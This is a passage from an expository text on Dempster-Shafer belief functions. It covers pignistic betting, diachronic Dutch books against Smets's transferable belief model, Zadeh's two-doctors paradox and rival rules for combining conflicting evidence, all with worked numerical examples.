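Suppose a bettor knows nothing about which state holds. If A pays more than B in every state, a pignistic bettor chooses A, because a single probability over states never favours an option that pays less in all of them. But if there are only three states, in which A pays 1, 2 and 101 and B pays 99, 100 and 0, the pignistic bettor chooses B. Jaffray holds that the two cases call for the same choice if each option has the same possible payoffs in both, because a bettor who knows nothing about the states should consider only the list of possible payoffs.

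Jaffray and Wakker (1994), in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, make this idea a principle called neutrality, which says that two options are equally good if they lead to the same belief function over outcomes. In their example, 60 per cent of a television shop's customers own a cheap set, 30 per cent a medium-priced one and 10 per cent an expensive one, and people buy either in the same price range or in the next one up. The masses for the next sale are therefore 0.6 on {cheap, medium}, 0.3 on {medium, expensive} and 0.1 on {expensive}. A shopkeeper who used pignistic probabilities would act as if half the owners of cheap sets were going to trade up. Jaffray and Wakker do not go beyond the masses, because nothing in the information supports that figure and, in their view, the number of possibilities in a set isn't relevant information.

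Smets says much the same about beliefs, since his argument from the three slips of paper depends on their number not being evidence. When betting, however, he counts the slips. He can answer that a bet forces a choice and belief doesn't, but Jaffray's rule also yields a choice, without any counting.

Jaffray's rule requires the agent to choose a degree of pessimism, and the evidence doesn't determine which. The rule also conflicts with the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which a choice between two options shouldn't depend on an outcome they share. In Ellsberg's urn, adding the same prize for yellow to the bet on red and the bet on black reverses the agent's preference between them. Jaffray and Wakker keep the principle for events whose probability is known and give it up for the rest. A pignistic bettor never violates the principle as long as the betting frame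 stays the same.

Shafer doubted that agents have utilities before anyone tries to elicit them. In a paper written in 1982 but not published until 2016, he proposed that they choose goals instead. In Denœux's account, each goal has a weight, and for each goal an act scores the weight times the sum of the belief and the plausibility that the act will achieve it. Suppose the detective's goals are to have the killer in custody, with weight 1, and to arrest no more than one person, with weight w. After the neighbour's testimony, arresting both men scores 0.7 + 1 = 1.7, and arresting Tom alone scores 0 + 1 + 2w, so the detective should arrest both if w is below 0.35. For each goal this amounts to Hurwicz's rule with α at one half, but the agent doesn't have to put a value on every outcome.

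Other rules don't always yield a decision. One of them, taken from the theory of sets of probabilities, keeps every option that is best under at least one compatible probability. In the investment example, it keeps shares 1 and 2. Share 2 is best under most compatible probabilities, but share 1 beats it by 31.4 to 30.2 if scenario 1 has a probability of 0.6 and scenario 3 has 0.4. Such rules avoid invented precision but may give the investor no reason to buy one share over the other.

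Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, object that neither Smets nor Jaffray made Dempster's rule part of a theory of decision, and they include it in their own. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, the agent matches each outcome to a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and the outcome's utility is the probability of the best one in that lottery. Denœux and Shenoy allow the lottery to be a belief function, with some mass on "best or worst", so the utility becomes an interval. If every such lottery has ordinary probabilities, the theory reduces to Jaffray's.

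One proposal is to describe an agent's attitude by a range of pessimism instead of a single index. An investor whose pessimism α lies between 0.4 and 0.6 values share 1 at 31.6 to 33.0 and share 4 at 33.1 to 38.5, and so prefers share 4. If α lies between 0.5 and 0.8, the investor values share 1 at 30.3 to 32.3 and share 4 at 27.7 to 35.8. Neither share is better at both ends, so the theory leaves them unranked.

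## Can an agent who reasons this way be led into a sure loss?

An agent who bets by pignistic probabilities cannot be led into a sure loss by bets made at a single time. The agent's prices obey the laws of probability, and in 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved that no finite set of bets at such prices guarantees a loss. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the same agent may still face a sure loss for breaking other norms, some of which concern how opinions should change.

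Smets's detective prices a contract on Tom, void if Phil is the killer, at 0.82 before the camera clears Phil and at 0.85 afterwards. A bettor could buy the contract from the detective at 0.82 and sell it back at 0.85, leaving the detective with a loss of 0.03.

### Bets before and after the news

David Lewis worked out how to turn a change of price like this into a certain loss, and Paul Teller published the argument in 1973. Take a contract that pays 1 if a claim A is true, with your price p refunded if some other claim E turns out false. You can't choose p freely, because two ordinary contracts have the same effect. One pays 1 if A and E are both true, and the other pays p if E is false. Together they cost P(A and E) + p × P(not E), and setting this equal to p gives

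$$p = \frac{P(A \text{ and } E)}{P(E)},$$

which is the usual conditional probability.

Now suppose that you will value a contract on A at q once you learn E, and that q is greater than p. Today a bettor buys the refundable contract from you for p. The bettor also buys from you a contract that pays q − p if E is false, at its fair price of P(not E) × (q − p). If E turns out true, the bettor sells the first contract back to you for q. You lose q − p on it and keep the price of the second contract. If E is false, you refund p and pay out on the second contract. Either way your loss comes to

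$$P(E) \times (q - p).$$

If q is less than p, the bettor takes the other side of each trade. The agent is safe only if q = p, so the argument applies to every rule that departs from Bayesian conditioning, even if the prices look sensible on each day. Brian Skyrms later proved the converse, that an agent who conditions can't lose in this way.

The bettor doesn't need to know more than you do about A or E, but must know your rule in advance. It must also be certain that you will learn whether E is true. The bettor couldn't complete the scheme if, for example, the detective's camera failed to show where an innocent Phil was.

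### The judge's loss

The murder of Mr Jones meets both conditions. After the throw of the die, the judge's pignistic probabilities are 1/2 for Mary and 1/4 each for Peter and Paul. A contract on Paul that is void if Peter is the killer therefore costs (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Once Peter's alibi moves the men's mass to Paul, a contract on Paul costs 1/2. The judge is sure to learn whether Peter did it, since an innocent Peter would certainly have an alibi.

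The bettor makes the trades above, with a second contract that pays 1/6 if Peter is the killer. The judge sells it for 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, and so loses 1/8 if Peter did it and gains 1/24 if he didn't. The bet is fair, since 1/4 × 1/8 = 3/4 × 1/24.

| The judge's trades | Peter did it | Paul did it | Mary did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: sells the contract on Paul, void if Peter did it, for 1/3 | 0 | −2/3 | +1/3 |
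| Before: sells the contract on Peter for 1/24 | −1/8 | +1/24 | +1/24 |
| After the alibi: buys a contract on Paul for 1/2 | no trade | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Total | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

If the judge might never hear about the alibi, the loss would no longer be certain, because a judge left holding only the first two trades would gain 3/8 if Mary did it.

The sure loss doesn't depend on the refundable contract, because news about Peter can raise the judge's price for "a man did it" from 1/2 to 1 but can never lower it. A judge who sells this contract today and buys it back tomorrow can never gain, and loses 1/2 if Peter is the killer. The bettor can spread that loss over every case by selling the judge, for 1/8, a contract that pays 1/2 if Peter did it. The judge then again loses 1/8 whoever the killer is. A Bayesian's price today is the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their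 probabilities. The judge's average is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 = 5/8, which exceeds today's price by 1/8, the amount of the sure loss.

The three soldiers case works the same way, but the loss is smaller. An attacker who is sure to see whether post 2 is empty prices a contract on post 1, void if post 2 is occupied, at 5/7. If post 2 turns out to be empty, the attacker then prices a contract on post 1 at 3/4. The certain loss is 1/72.

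### The reply of Smets and Kennes

Smets answered the charge in a 1993 workshop paper whose title begins "No Dutch Book can be built against the TBM" (transferable belief model). He concedes in the rest of the title that the model doesn't update by Bayes's rule. In his annotated list of papers, Smets describes the paper as dealing with decisions over time. He and Kennes also replied to the charge in their 1994 paper, which Yager and Liu reprint.

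That reply distinguishes two ways of taking a fact into account. In factual conditioning, the agent has learned the fact, so it transfers the masses and then computes betting probabilities. In hypothetical conditioning, the agent hasn't learned the fact but is pricing a bet that will be void if the fact is false, so it computes betting probabilities first and then applies ordinary conditioning to them. For the judge, the factual price is 1/2 and the hypothetical price is 1/3. Smets and Kennes find the distinction in Ramsey, who observed that the odds someone gives on a bet valid only if Q is true may differ from the odds they would give after learning Q, since learning it might "profoundly alter his whole system of beliefs".

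Smets and Kennes conclude that nobody can build a Dutch book over time, because no set of bets can treat the same fact, such as the alibi, as unknown to the judge in some bets and accepted in others.

The construction is blocked only by the assumption that bets form a set if the agent places them all in one state of knowledge. This assumption correctly describes how the judge sets prices on any given day. But the contract sold before the alibi is still in force afterwards, and the judge must settle it together with the later one. The assumption would also protect any rule that yields a probability at each moment. A judge who became certain of Paul's guilt on hearing the alibi could invoke it too, although a bettor could take a sure 3/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 1/2 from that judge.

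Smets and Kennes credit P. Garbolino with an example that shows why timing matters, and it applies to the power-plant guard. Before reading that C1 and D1 are equivalent, the guard pays 0.45 for a contract on C1 and 0.60 for one on "D2 or D3", both below the pignistic prices. After the guard reads this, exactly one of the contracts will pay, so the guard has spent 1.05 to win 1.

Smets and Kennes rely on the rule of one betting frame for each decision, under which the guard would reject one of the bets. But the guard has already accepted both. A better answer is that the guard might have learned something else. If C1 had turned out to be equivalent to "D2 or D3", either both contracts would have paid or neither would. A Bayesian who had bought both contracts would also lose 0.05 on learning that C1 and D1 are equivalent. The guard's loss depends on what the guard learns, whereas the judge's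 loss is certain from the start.

The judge cannot avoid the sure loss by choosing a different betting frame. After the alibi, all the mass is on single suspects, so Paul's probability is 1/2 in every frame. Before the alibi, his probability x depends on how finely the available stakes divide the two men, and the certain loss is 1/4 − x/2. The loss disappears only if x is 1/2, and no way of dividing the men gives Paul all of their shared mass. A bettor could even increase the loss by offering separate stakes on four versions of Peter, according to whether he owns a hat and whether he owns a dog. Then x falls from 0.25 to 0.1 and the loss rises from 0.125 to 0.2.

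The plausibility transformation removes the loss because it agrees with ordinary conditioning as long as the frame stays fixed. The refundable contract on Paul and the contract on him after the alibi both cost 1/2. But the transformation underprices Mary, whose chance is known from the die, and so breaks Smets's linearity requirement. An agent who keeps all three of his requirements for betting probabilities, along with the transfer of masses, must price the two contracts differently.

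### Snow's criticism and a proposed repair

In 1998 Snow developed one of Smets and Kennes's examples into a Dutch book, and argued that the condition that makes it possible conflicts with a widely shared intuition about belief revision. Zhou and Feng, in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors*, accept that the model is vulnerable and attribute this to its separation of betting from believing.

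They illustrate the need for a change with an old puzzle about three prisoners. The authorities have picked one of a, b and c at random for execution. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will go free, and the jailer truthfully names b. Prisoner a doesn't know how the jailer chooses when both b and c are going free. In the model, a therefore puts 1/3 on "a dies" without dividing it between the two names the jailer might give, another 1/3 on "b dies and the jailer names c", and the last 1/3 on "c dies and the jailer names b". The jailer's answer rules out the second possibility, and a's belief that a will die rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

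The same thing happens if the jailer names c. Prisoner a knows beforehand that the price of a contract on "a dies" will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the jailer says. A bettor who buys the contract before the jailer speaks and sells it back afterwards is certain to make 1/6, with no refundable contract or side bet. Choosing a different betting frame doesn't prevent this, because no mass covers more than one prisoner's death.

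A Bayesian could also reach 1/2 on hearing b's name, by assuming that the jailer names b whenever there is a choice. But on that assumption, hearing c's name would show that b is going to die and a is safe. No single opinion about the jailer gives 1/2 whichever name a hears. Smets can still say that a has no opinion about the jailer, but a's prices after the two possible answers match those of two incompatible opinions. The rise to 1/2 comes from rescaling. When the jailer names b, the 1/3 on b's death moves to the empty set, and belief in a's death stays at 1/3 until a divides by the remaining 2/3. Betting probabilities must add up to one, so a has to do that division before betting.

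To remedy this, Zhou and Feng add a prior probability over the frame. They keep one mass function for the evidence and derive a second for decisions by multiplying each mass by the prior probability of its set and rescaling. Their rule for updating the second function makes conditioning agree with the pignistic transformation.

Suppose the judge in the murder case gives the three suspects equal priors and assigns decision masses of 0.5 to Mary and 0.5 to the two men. When the alibi rules out Peter, only half of the men's mass passes to Paul, because he has half of that set's prior probability. This leaves 0.25 on Paul and 0.5 on Mary, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. The price after the alibi then matches the price of the refundable contract, so the bettor has no difference to exploit.

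But this is the Bayesian answer with an even split between Peter and Paul, and it depends on that prior. If the judge had thought Paul twice as likely as Peter beforehand, Paul would get 0.4 instead of 1/3. Zhou and Feng designed their extension partly for agents whose background knowledge is already probabilistic, and those agents can use it without further assumptions. The judge, however, adopted Smets's model to avoid having an opinion about how the boss chooses between Peter and Paul, and the extension requires such an opinion.

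### How much a loss over time proves

The judge may never lose money, and a bettor who took the other side of every trade in the table would give the judge a certain gain of 1/8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes similar points about Dutch books at a single moment, where the loss can still count as a symptom of inconsistency. Two prices set on the same day can contradict each other. The inconsistency is harder to identify over time, because a person who changes their mind overnight hasn't contradicted themselves.

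*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with seeing in 1967 that an agent who moves to new probabilities without conditioning can't be exploited merely for that reason. The agent becomes exploitable this way only if it has specified in advance how each possible piece of news will change its probabilities. Christensen, who defends the Dutch book argument for beliefs held at a single time, compares the agent at two times to a married couple. If the spouses have different degrees of belief, a bettor who trades with both can be sure of profiting from the household, though neither spouse need be irrational.

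The argument also seems to prove too much. Philosophers have used it to support Reflection, the principle that your opinions now should match those you expect to have later. If you expect to be drunk tonight and sure that you can drive home safely, you shouldn't adopt that confidence this afternoon. Yet a bettor who knows how drink affects you could offer you bets that guarantee you a loss. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes a stricter test, which counts people as incoherent only if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. By this test, the argument works for the laws of probability but fails for Reflection. The paper leaves open whether it works for conditioning.

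A defender of Smets can use these doubts, but they help the judge less than they help someone who changes their mind. Hacking's observation doesn't apply, because the transfer of masses and the pignistic formula together form a rule specified in advance. Unlike the drinker, who disowns tonight's confidence, the judge approves of tomorrow's price. Today the judge values a contract on Paul at 1/3 if Peter turns out to have an alibi, but plans to pay 1/2 for it in that case. By today's betting probabilities, the planned purchase loses 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8 on average. The judge should therefore be willing to pay up to 1/8 today for someone to prevent the purchase tomorrow, even if no bettor is trying to exploit anyone.

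The judge could avoid this conflict by deciding before the news arrives what to buy if Peter has an alibi and what to buy if he doesn't. Under today's pignistic probabilities, the best plan prices a bet on Paul's guilt at 1/3 after the alibi. This doesn't change the masses, so the judge can still believe in Paul's guilt to degree 0.5 while betting at 1/3. But planning ahead gives up much of what the model was supposed to offer. Smets held that the models based on belief functions differ mainly in how they update, and he justified having two levels by the different decisions they lead to after new evidence. A judge who plans ahead makes the same decisions as a Bayesian whenever the news is foreseeable. The transferred masses would then affect bets only after news that nobody had planned for, such as an unexpected witness. Lewis's bettor can't exploit those bets because the judge had set no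 price that depended on the news.

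## Should conflict between pieces of evidence be normalised away?

Normalisation, which raised the price of a bet on a in the three prisoners puzzle, has been controversial since 1979, when Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, questioned it in a Berkeley memorandum. Smets says he decided to abandon it in 1980, when he discussed it with Zadeh and Ronald Yager in Acapulco.

### Zadeh's two doctors

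Zadeh's best-known example appeared in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, a brain tumour or concussion. Doctor A puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a tumour. Doctor B puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. Combining the two reports gives four products:

| | A: {meningitis}, 0.99 | A: {tumour}, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **B: {concussion}, 0.99** | ∅, 0.9801 | ∅, 0.0099 |
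| **B: {tumour}, 0.01** | ∅, 0.0099 | {tumour}, 0.0001 |

The conjunctive rule assigns a mass of 0.0001 to a tumour and 0.9999 to the empty set. Dempster's rule then divides the tumour's mass by 1 − 0.9999, which makes a tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

The size of the doctors' doubts does not affect the result. If each doctor gives a tumour 0.1 instead of 0.01, Dempster's rule still makes it certain. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this independence from the inputs as harder to accept than the original example. The dispute continues, and *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calls the case a "critical failure" in how the theory handles conflict.

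Smets's alternative changes the agent's beliefs but not the patient's treatment. With mass 0.0001 on a tumour and the rest on the empty set, belief in a tumour is only 0.0001. But the pignistic formula divides by 1 − m(∅), so the betting probability of a tumour is 1, as it is under Dempster's rule. *General combination rules* objects that Smets has only postponed the problem, and this is correct for a hospital that has to treat the patient today. Smets therefore needs a reason to leave the conflict unnormalised until a decision is due.

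### Smets's arguments against redistribution

Smets gives two such reasons in *The Nature of the unnormalized Beliefs encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (1992). When an agent learns that every answer outside a set A is impossible, the mass on sets entirely outside A, which totals bel(not A), has no part of A to move to. The agent can either assign it to the empty set or redistribute it among the subsets of A.

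The first argument is that normalisation raises plausibilities. Smets defines the plausibility of a claim as the maximum justified support it could ever gain, so it shouldn't increase when the agent learns something. For instance, if a camera clears both men after the neighbour's testimony, Ann's plausibility should stay at 0.3, but normalisation raises it to 1.

Smets admits that this argument "can be questioned", because it depends on a particular definition of plausibility. The argument also has a consequence that most people would reject. For a fair die, the plausibility of a six equals its probability, 1/6. Learning that the number is even raises the probability to 1/3, which is impossible under the definition. In *About Updating*, Smets himself presents ordinary conditional probability as a special case of normalised conditioning.

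The second argument concerns chance. Suppose a random device selects belief function bel′ with probability p and bel″ with probability 1 − p. Before the agent sees the result, the agent's belief in each claim X is

$$bel(X) = p\,bel'(X) + (1-p)\,bel''(X).$$

Smets requires the same relation to hold, with the same p, after the agent conditions all three functions on A. The order in which the agent mixes and conditions therefore doesn't affect the result.

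To see what this implies, write Ā for the set of excluded answers. Under any rule that redistributes the stranded mass, the new belief in X is

$$bel_A(X) = bel(X \cup \bar{A}) - bel(\bar{A}) + g(bel(\bar{A})).$$

The first two terms cover the masses that moved into A, and g gives the share of the stranded mass that goes to support X. The first two terms already mix in the required way, so the requirement applies to g. If x and y are the amounts stranded under bel′ and bel″, and g′ and g″ are the corresponding shares, then

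$$g(px + (1-p)y) = p\,g'(x) + (1-p)\,g''(y).$$

Only linear functions satisfy this equation for all p, x and y, so g(x) = ax + b. When X is Ā, the first two terms cancel and the new belief in the excluded answers is ax + b. That belief has to be 0 however much mass was stranded, so a and b are both 0 and the agent can't redistribute any of that mass.

The last step assumes without justification that a set inside A receives the same share of the stranded mass as Ā does. A rule could instead give all of it to A as a whole, which would raise belief in A and leave belief in Ā at 0. Yager and Jürg Kohlas proposed this kind of conditioning, and it satisfies the mixing requirement because each new mass is a sum of old ones. The second argument therefore rules out normalisation but not every kind of redistribution. Only the weaker first argument counts against Yager and Kohlas's rule, which raises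 plausibilities.

A Bayesian will also dispute the requirement that p stay the same. Suppose a hospital tosses a fair coin to pick a patient from one of two wards, and a test then rules out meningitis:

| | Meningitis | Tumour | Concussion | Tumour, given no meningitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ward 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Even mixture of the wards | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

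If the hospital conditions each ward's figures and then mixes the results evenly, the probability of a tumour is 0.5. If it mixes first and then conditions, the probability is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. The second figure is right because few patients in ward 1 would pass the test, so passing it lowers the probability that the patient came from there from 1/2 to 1/9. The two calculations agree if the hospital uses these updated weights when it mixes the conditioned figures.

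Smets could decline to revise the detective's trust in the neighbour because the detective had no probabilities for the suspects. That defence isn't available here, because every chance is known, but leaving the mass on the empty set still leads to the right answer. Ward 1's masses after the test are 0.10 on a tumour and 0.90 on the empty set, and ward 2's are 0.80 on concussion and 0.20 on the empty set. Mixing them evenly gives 0.05 on a tumour, 0.40 on concussion and 0.55 on the empty set, and normalising then gives 0.11 on a tumour. The empty-set masses change the wards' weights, so normalising each ward's figures before mixing loses the information needed to mix them correctly.

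This success is awkward for Smets's account of betting, because averaging the two wards' pignistic probabilities after the test gives 0.5. The linearity he requires of betting probabilities fails whenever the belief functions being mixed assign different amounts of mass to the empty set.

### If both doctors are right

Defenders of Dempster's rule say that the strange diagnosis comes from what Zadeh's doctors assert. Doctor A puts no mass on any set that contains concussion, so concussion has a plausibility of 0. Doctor B rules out meningitis in the same way. If the patient has one of the three conditions and both doctors are right about what they exclude, it must be a tumour. The 0.99 figures don't matter because each one supports a diagnosis that the other doctor has declared impossible.

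Bayesians reach the same conclusion. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, explain that one should multiply two probability reports and rescale the result when both reports are well calibrated and start from the same prior, and their evidence is independent given the true answer. Their formula is for yes-or-no questions, but the same reasoning extends to three equally likely diseases. The products are 0.99 × 0 for meningitis, 0 × 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 × 0.01 for a tumour, so after rescaling the tumour is certain. Any other prior gives the same result unless it rules out a tumour. An objection to Dempster's rule in this case therefore also applies to Bayes's rule.

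The zeros matter so much that rephrasing the question reverses the answer. If each doctor reports only on whether the patient has a tumour, both say "no" to degree 0.99. The formula that Tammet and colleagues give, with even prior odds, then makes the probability of a tumour

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2 + 0.99^2} \approx 0.0001,$$

and Dempster's rule on a two-answer frame gives the same figure. The doctors agree that there is no tumour, but for incompatible reasons, and the two-answer frame hides the incompatibility. A defender can fairly say that the three-answer frame uses more of what the doctors reported.

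Wilson (1993), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, makes the most careful case for normalising. He starts from Dempster's model, in which each source has possible states with known probabilities. The neighbour, for example, may be reliable or unreliable. If two states together leave no possible answer, they can't both hold, so a combination rule must give probability 0 to that pair and to any pair that includes a state already known to be impossible.

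Wilson adds two assumptions: that certain evidence which doesn't clash with a source leaves the source's probabilities unchanged, and that ruling out one of a source's states has the same effect before combination as after it. Suppose the detective combines the neighbour's and the driver's evidence and then learns that the neighbour was drunk and unreliable. For that case, Dempster's rule had put 0.310 on {Ann} and 0.207 on the whole frame. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.6 and 0.4, the same values as the driver's evidence alone. Wilson proves that Dempster's rule is the only one that satisfies all these conditions.

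The conjunctive rule keeps mass on pairs of states that can't both hold. Someone who accepts Dempster's picture and is sure the frame is complete has no good reason to keep that mass. Smets can reject that picture because his masses aren't probabilities of states.

Wilson also points out a weakness in the usual defence of Dempster's rule, which treats the sources as independent and then rules out incompatible pairs. If the detective already knows that some pairs are impossible, the sources aren't independent. Shafer's coded messages avoid this difficulty because the senders pick their codes independently before anyone finds that some combinations clash. Doctors examining the same patient don't fit this example so easily. Wilson's own proof doesn't assume independence, but he calls the assumption about ruling out states "rather a strong one" and says it isn't clear when it should hold.

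Zadeh favoured refusing to combine such reports at all. Zadeh and Ralescu (1986), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe a table with a row for each individual and a column for each source, where each source enters a set of possible answers in every row. Two sources are combinable only if their masses could come from a table in which their sets overlap in every row. No such table exists for the two doctors, because doctor A's {meningitis} overlaps neither of doctor B's sets.

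This test is too strict for the detective. The driver's 0.6 on {Ann} can be paired without conflict only with the neighbour's 0.3 on the whole frame, so half of it would have to clash with {Phil, Tom}. By this test, the testimony of two witnesses who contradict each other cannot be combined if their reliabilities add up to more than 1. That makes sense if the masses are proportions of a population, but a detective who trusts each witness to a limited degree can explain the contradiction by supposing that one of them is wrong.

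### A small amount of doubt

Zadeh's example leaves no room for a doctor to be wrong. Shafer's method for allowing that possibility is discounting, which moves part of a source's mass to the whole frame. If the source is reliable to degree λ, the new masses are

$$m'(A) = \lambda\,m(A) \ \text{for } A \neq \Omega, \qquad m'(\Omega) = 1 - \lambda + \lambda\,m(\Omega),$$

as *Evaluating Evidential Reliability In Pattern Recognition Based On Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets* (2024) sets out. The detective's treatment of the neighbour is an example, with the plain statement "a man" discounted at λ = 0.7.

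Discounting both doctors by 10 per cent leaves each with 0.891 on the favoured diagnosis, 0.009 on a tumour and 0.1 on the whole frame:

| | A: {meningitis}, 0.891 | A: {tumour}, 0.009 | A: Ω, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: {concussion}, 0.891** | ∅, 0.7939 | ∅, 0.0080 | {concussion}, 0.0891 |
| **B: {tumour}, 0.009** | ∅, 0.0080 | {tumour}, 0.0001 | {tumour}, 0.0009 |
| **B: Ω, 0.1** | {meningitis}, 0.0891 | {tumour}, 0.0009 | Ω, 0.0100 |

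Normalising divides the masses that aren't on the empty set by their total, 0.190. Meningitis and concussion each get 0.469, a tumour gets 0.010 and the whole frame gets 0.053. This is a sensible summary of the opinions of two doctors who strongly disagree and are each probably, but not certainly, right.

Much smaller discounts have nearly the same effect:

| Discount for each doctor | Empty set before normalising | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
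|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.9997 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.340 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.057 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 |

If each doctor has a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, the other two diagnoses come almost level with the tumour. This supports the defenders, since no one trusts a doctor more than that. Wilson thinks Shafer answered Zadeh convincingly in 1984. According to the dst R package's *Zadeh Example*, Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the surprise comes more from how Zadeh modelled the situation than from the rule.

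*DSmT*, which presents a rival theory of combination, replies that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. That is true, but the original may have no sensible answer, because its doctors are infallible and nearly certain of incompatible diagnoses.

The critics still have a point that normalisation is sensitive to small differences in trust. The empty-set mass barely changes between the first two rows of the table, but belief in a tumour drops from 1 to 0.34. Someone who normalises has to distinguish complete trust from trust that falls short by one part in ten thousand, and nobody can judge reliability that finely.

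Discounting also requires information that the doctors' reports don't contain. If the hospital discounts only doctor B by 10 per cent, meningitis gets 0.989, and if it discounts only doctor A by the same amount, concussion gets 0.989. Smets says that a large mass on the empty set should lead the agent to reconsider the sources, and that deciding which one to distrust requires information from outside the model. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that any level of conflict chosen as the threshold for no longer trusting the normalised result is arbitrary.

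### Normalising once or at every step

An agent with many sources could normalise after each combination, as Shafer does, or keep the mass on the empty set and normalise once at the end. The two procedures always give the same final masses. *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) describes Dempster's rule as the conjunctive rule followed by normalisation, and the equivalence can be proved from this in a few lines.

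Let m₁ be any mass function with less than all its mass on the empty set. Normalising it multiplies the mass on every non-empty set by the same constant, k = 1/(1 − m₁(∅)). Now combine the result with m₂. For any non-empty set A, the combined mass is

$$\sum_{B \cap C = A} k\,m_1(B)\,m_2(C) = k\,m_{12}(A),$$

because two sets can have a non-empty intersection only if both are non-empty. Normalising early therefore multiplies every surviving mass by k and leaves their proportions alone. The final normalisation removes k, since it divides each mass by their total. The same reasoning covers any number of sources, and it covers conditioning, which is a special case of combination.

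The detective can check this with a third witness, a shopkeeper of reliability 0.5, who also says that the killer is a woman:

| | {Phil, Tom} | {Ann} | Ω | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two witnesses, unnormalised | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Adding the shopkeeper | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Normalised at the end | 0.318 | 0.545 | 0.136 | 0 |
| First two witnesses, normalised | 0.483 | 0.310 | 0.207 | 0 |
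| Adding the shopkeeper | 0.241 | 0.414 | 0.103 | 0.241 |
| Normalised again | 0.318 | 0.545 | 0.136 | 0 |

The detective who normalises early finishes with the same beliefs but loses the total of 0.56 on the empty set. The detective can recover it only if they wrote down the two divisors, 0.58 and 0.759, because the total is 1 minus their product, 0.44.

Wilson calls it "perverse" to treat the frame as possibly incomplete during the calculation and complete at the end, and warns that this could lead to unreliable results. His warning is mistaken if the agent only combines and conditions, because treating the frame as complete throughout gives the same results. His complaint that the procedure poorly justifies Dempster's rule is still reasonable.

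The equivalence does not hold for every operation. It fails for mixing, as the example of the two wards showed, and for discounting a combined report. Suppose the hospital combines Zadeh's two reports and then learns of a 10 per cent chance that a clerk put both in the wrong patient's file. If it normalised when combining them, discounting lowers the mass on a tumour from 1 to 0.9. If it kept the conflict, discounting leaves 0.00009 on a tumour, 0.1 on the whole frame and about 0.9 on the empty set. Normalising then leaves only 0.0009 on a tumour and the rest on the whole frame.

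The second answer is better. Two reports from the right file would almost never be compatible, given how the doctors distributed their masses, whereas reports from the wrong file place no constraint on this patient. The clash is therefore strong evidence for a clerical error, and normalising too soon discards it. A Bayesian calculation with the same figures also gives a probability of 0.0009 that the file was right.

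### Other places to put the conflict

Several rules keep the total at one without rescaling. Yager's rule moves the conflicting mass to the whole frame, which treats it as ignorance. A rule by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade moves each conflicting product to the union of the two sets that clashed. The 0.9801 that comes from doctor A's meningitis and doctor B's concussion goes to {meningitis, concussion}, on the assumption that one of the doctors is right. In Zadeh's example the rules give these results:

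| Rule | Mass on {tumour} | Where the other 0.9999 goes | Betting probability of a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 0.0001 | ∅ | 1 |
| Dempster | 1 | Nowhere, since the rule rescales | 1 |
| Yager | 0.0001 | Ω | 0.333 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.0001 | {meningitis, concussion} 0.9801, and 0.0099 on each of the other pairs | 0.010 |

*Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* finds the same pattern when the doctors' figures are 0.9 and 0.1.

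Dubois and Prade's rule gives the most natural diagnosis. Its betting probabilities are 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. These are the averages of the doctors' opinions, as they always are when both sources are probabilities. The disjunctive rule, which assumes only that at least one source is right, gives the same masses in this example. The dst R package obtains them with Dempster's rule by modelling each doctor's diagnosis as a separate variable and stating that the patient's disease matches at least one of them.

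The disjunctive rule loses more information when sources agree. If the neighbour and the driver had both said "a man", it would put only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 on {Phil, Tom}. Dubois and Prade's rule would put 0.88 there, as the conjunctive rule would, because it takes unions only where the sets don't overlap.

The results of Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule depend on the order in which sources are combined. Suppose that one doctor is certain of meningitis and two others are certain of concussion. If the hospital combines the first doctor's report with a second's, Yager's rule gives total ignorance, and adding the third report makes concussion certain. If it starts with the two doctors who agree, the result is total ignorance. Under Dubois and Prade's rule, the first order also ends in certain concussion, but the second ends with all the mass on {meningitis, concussion}. The hospital can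 avoid this by storing every report and combining them all at once. With Yager's rule, it can instead store only the unnormalised combined masses and move the conflict to the whole frame at the end.

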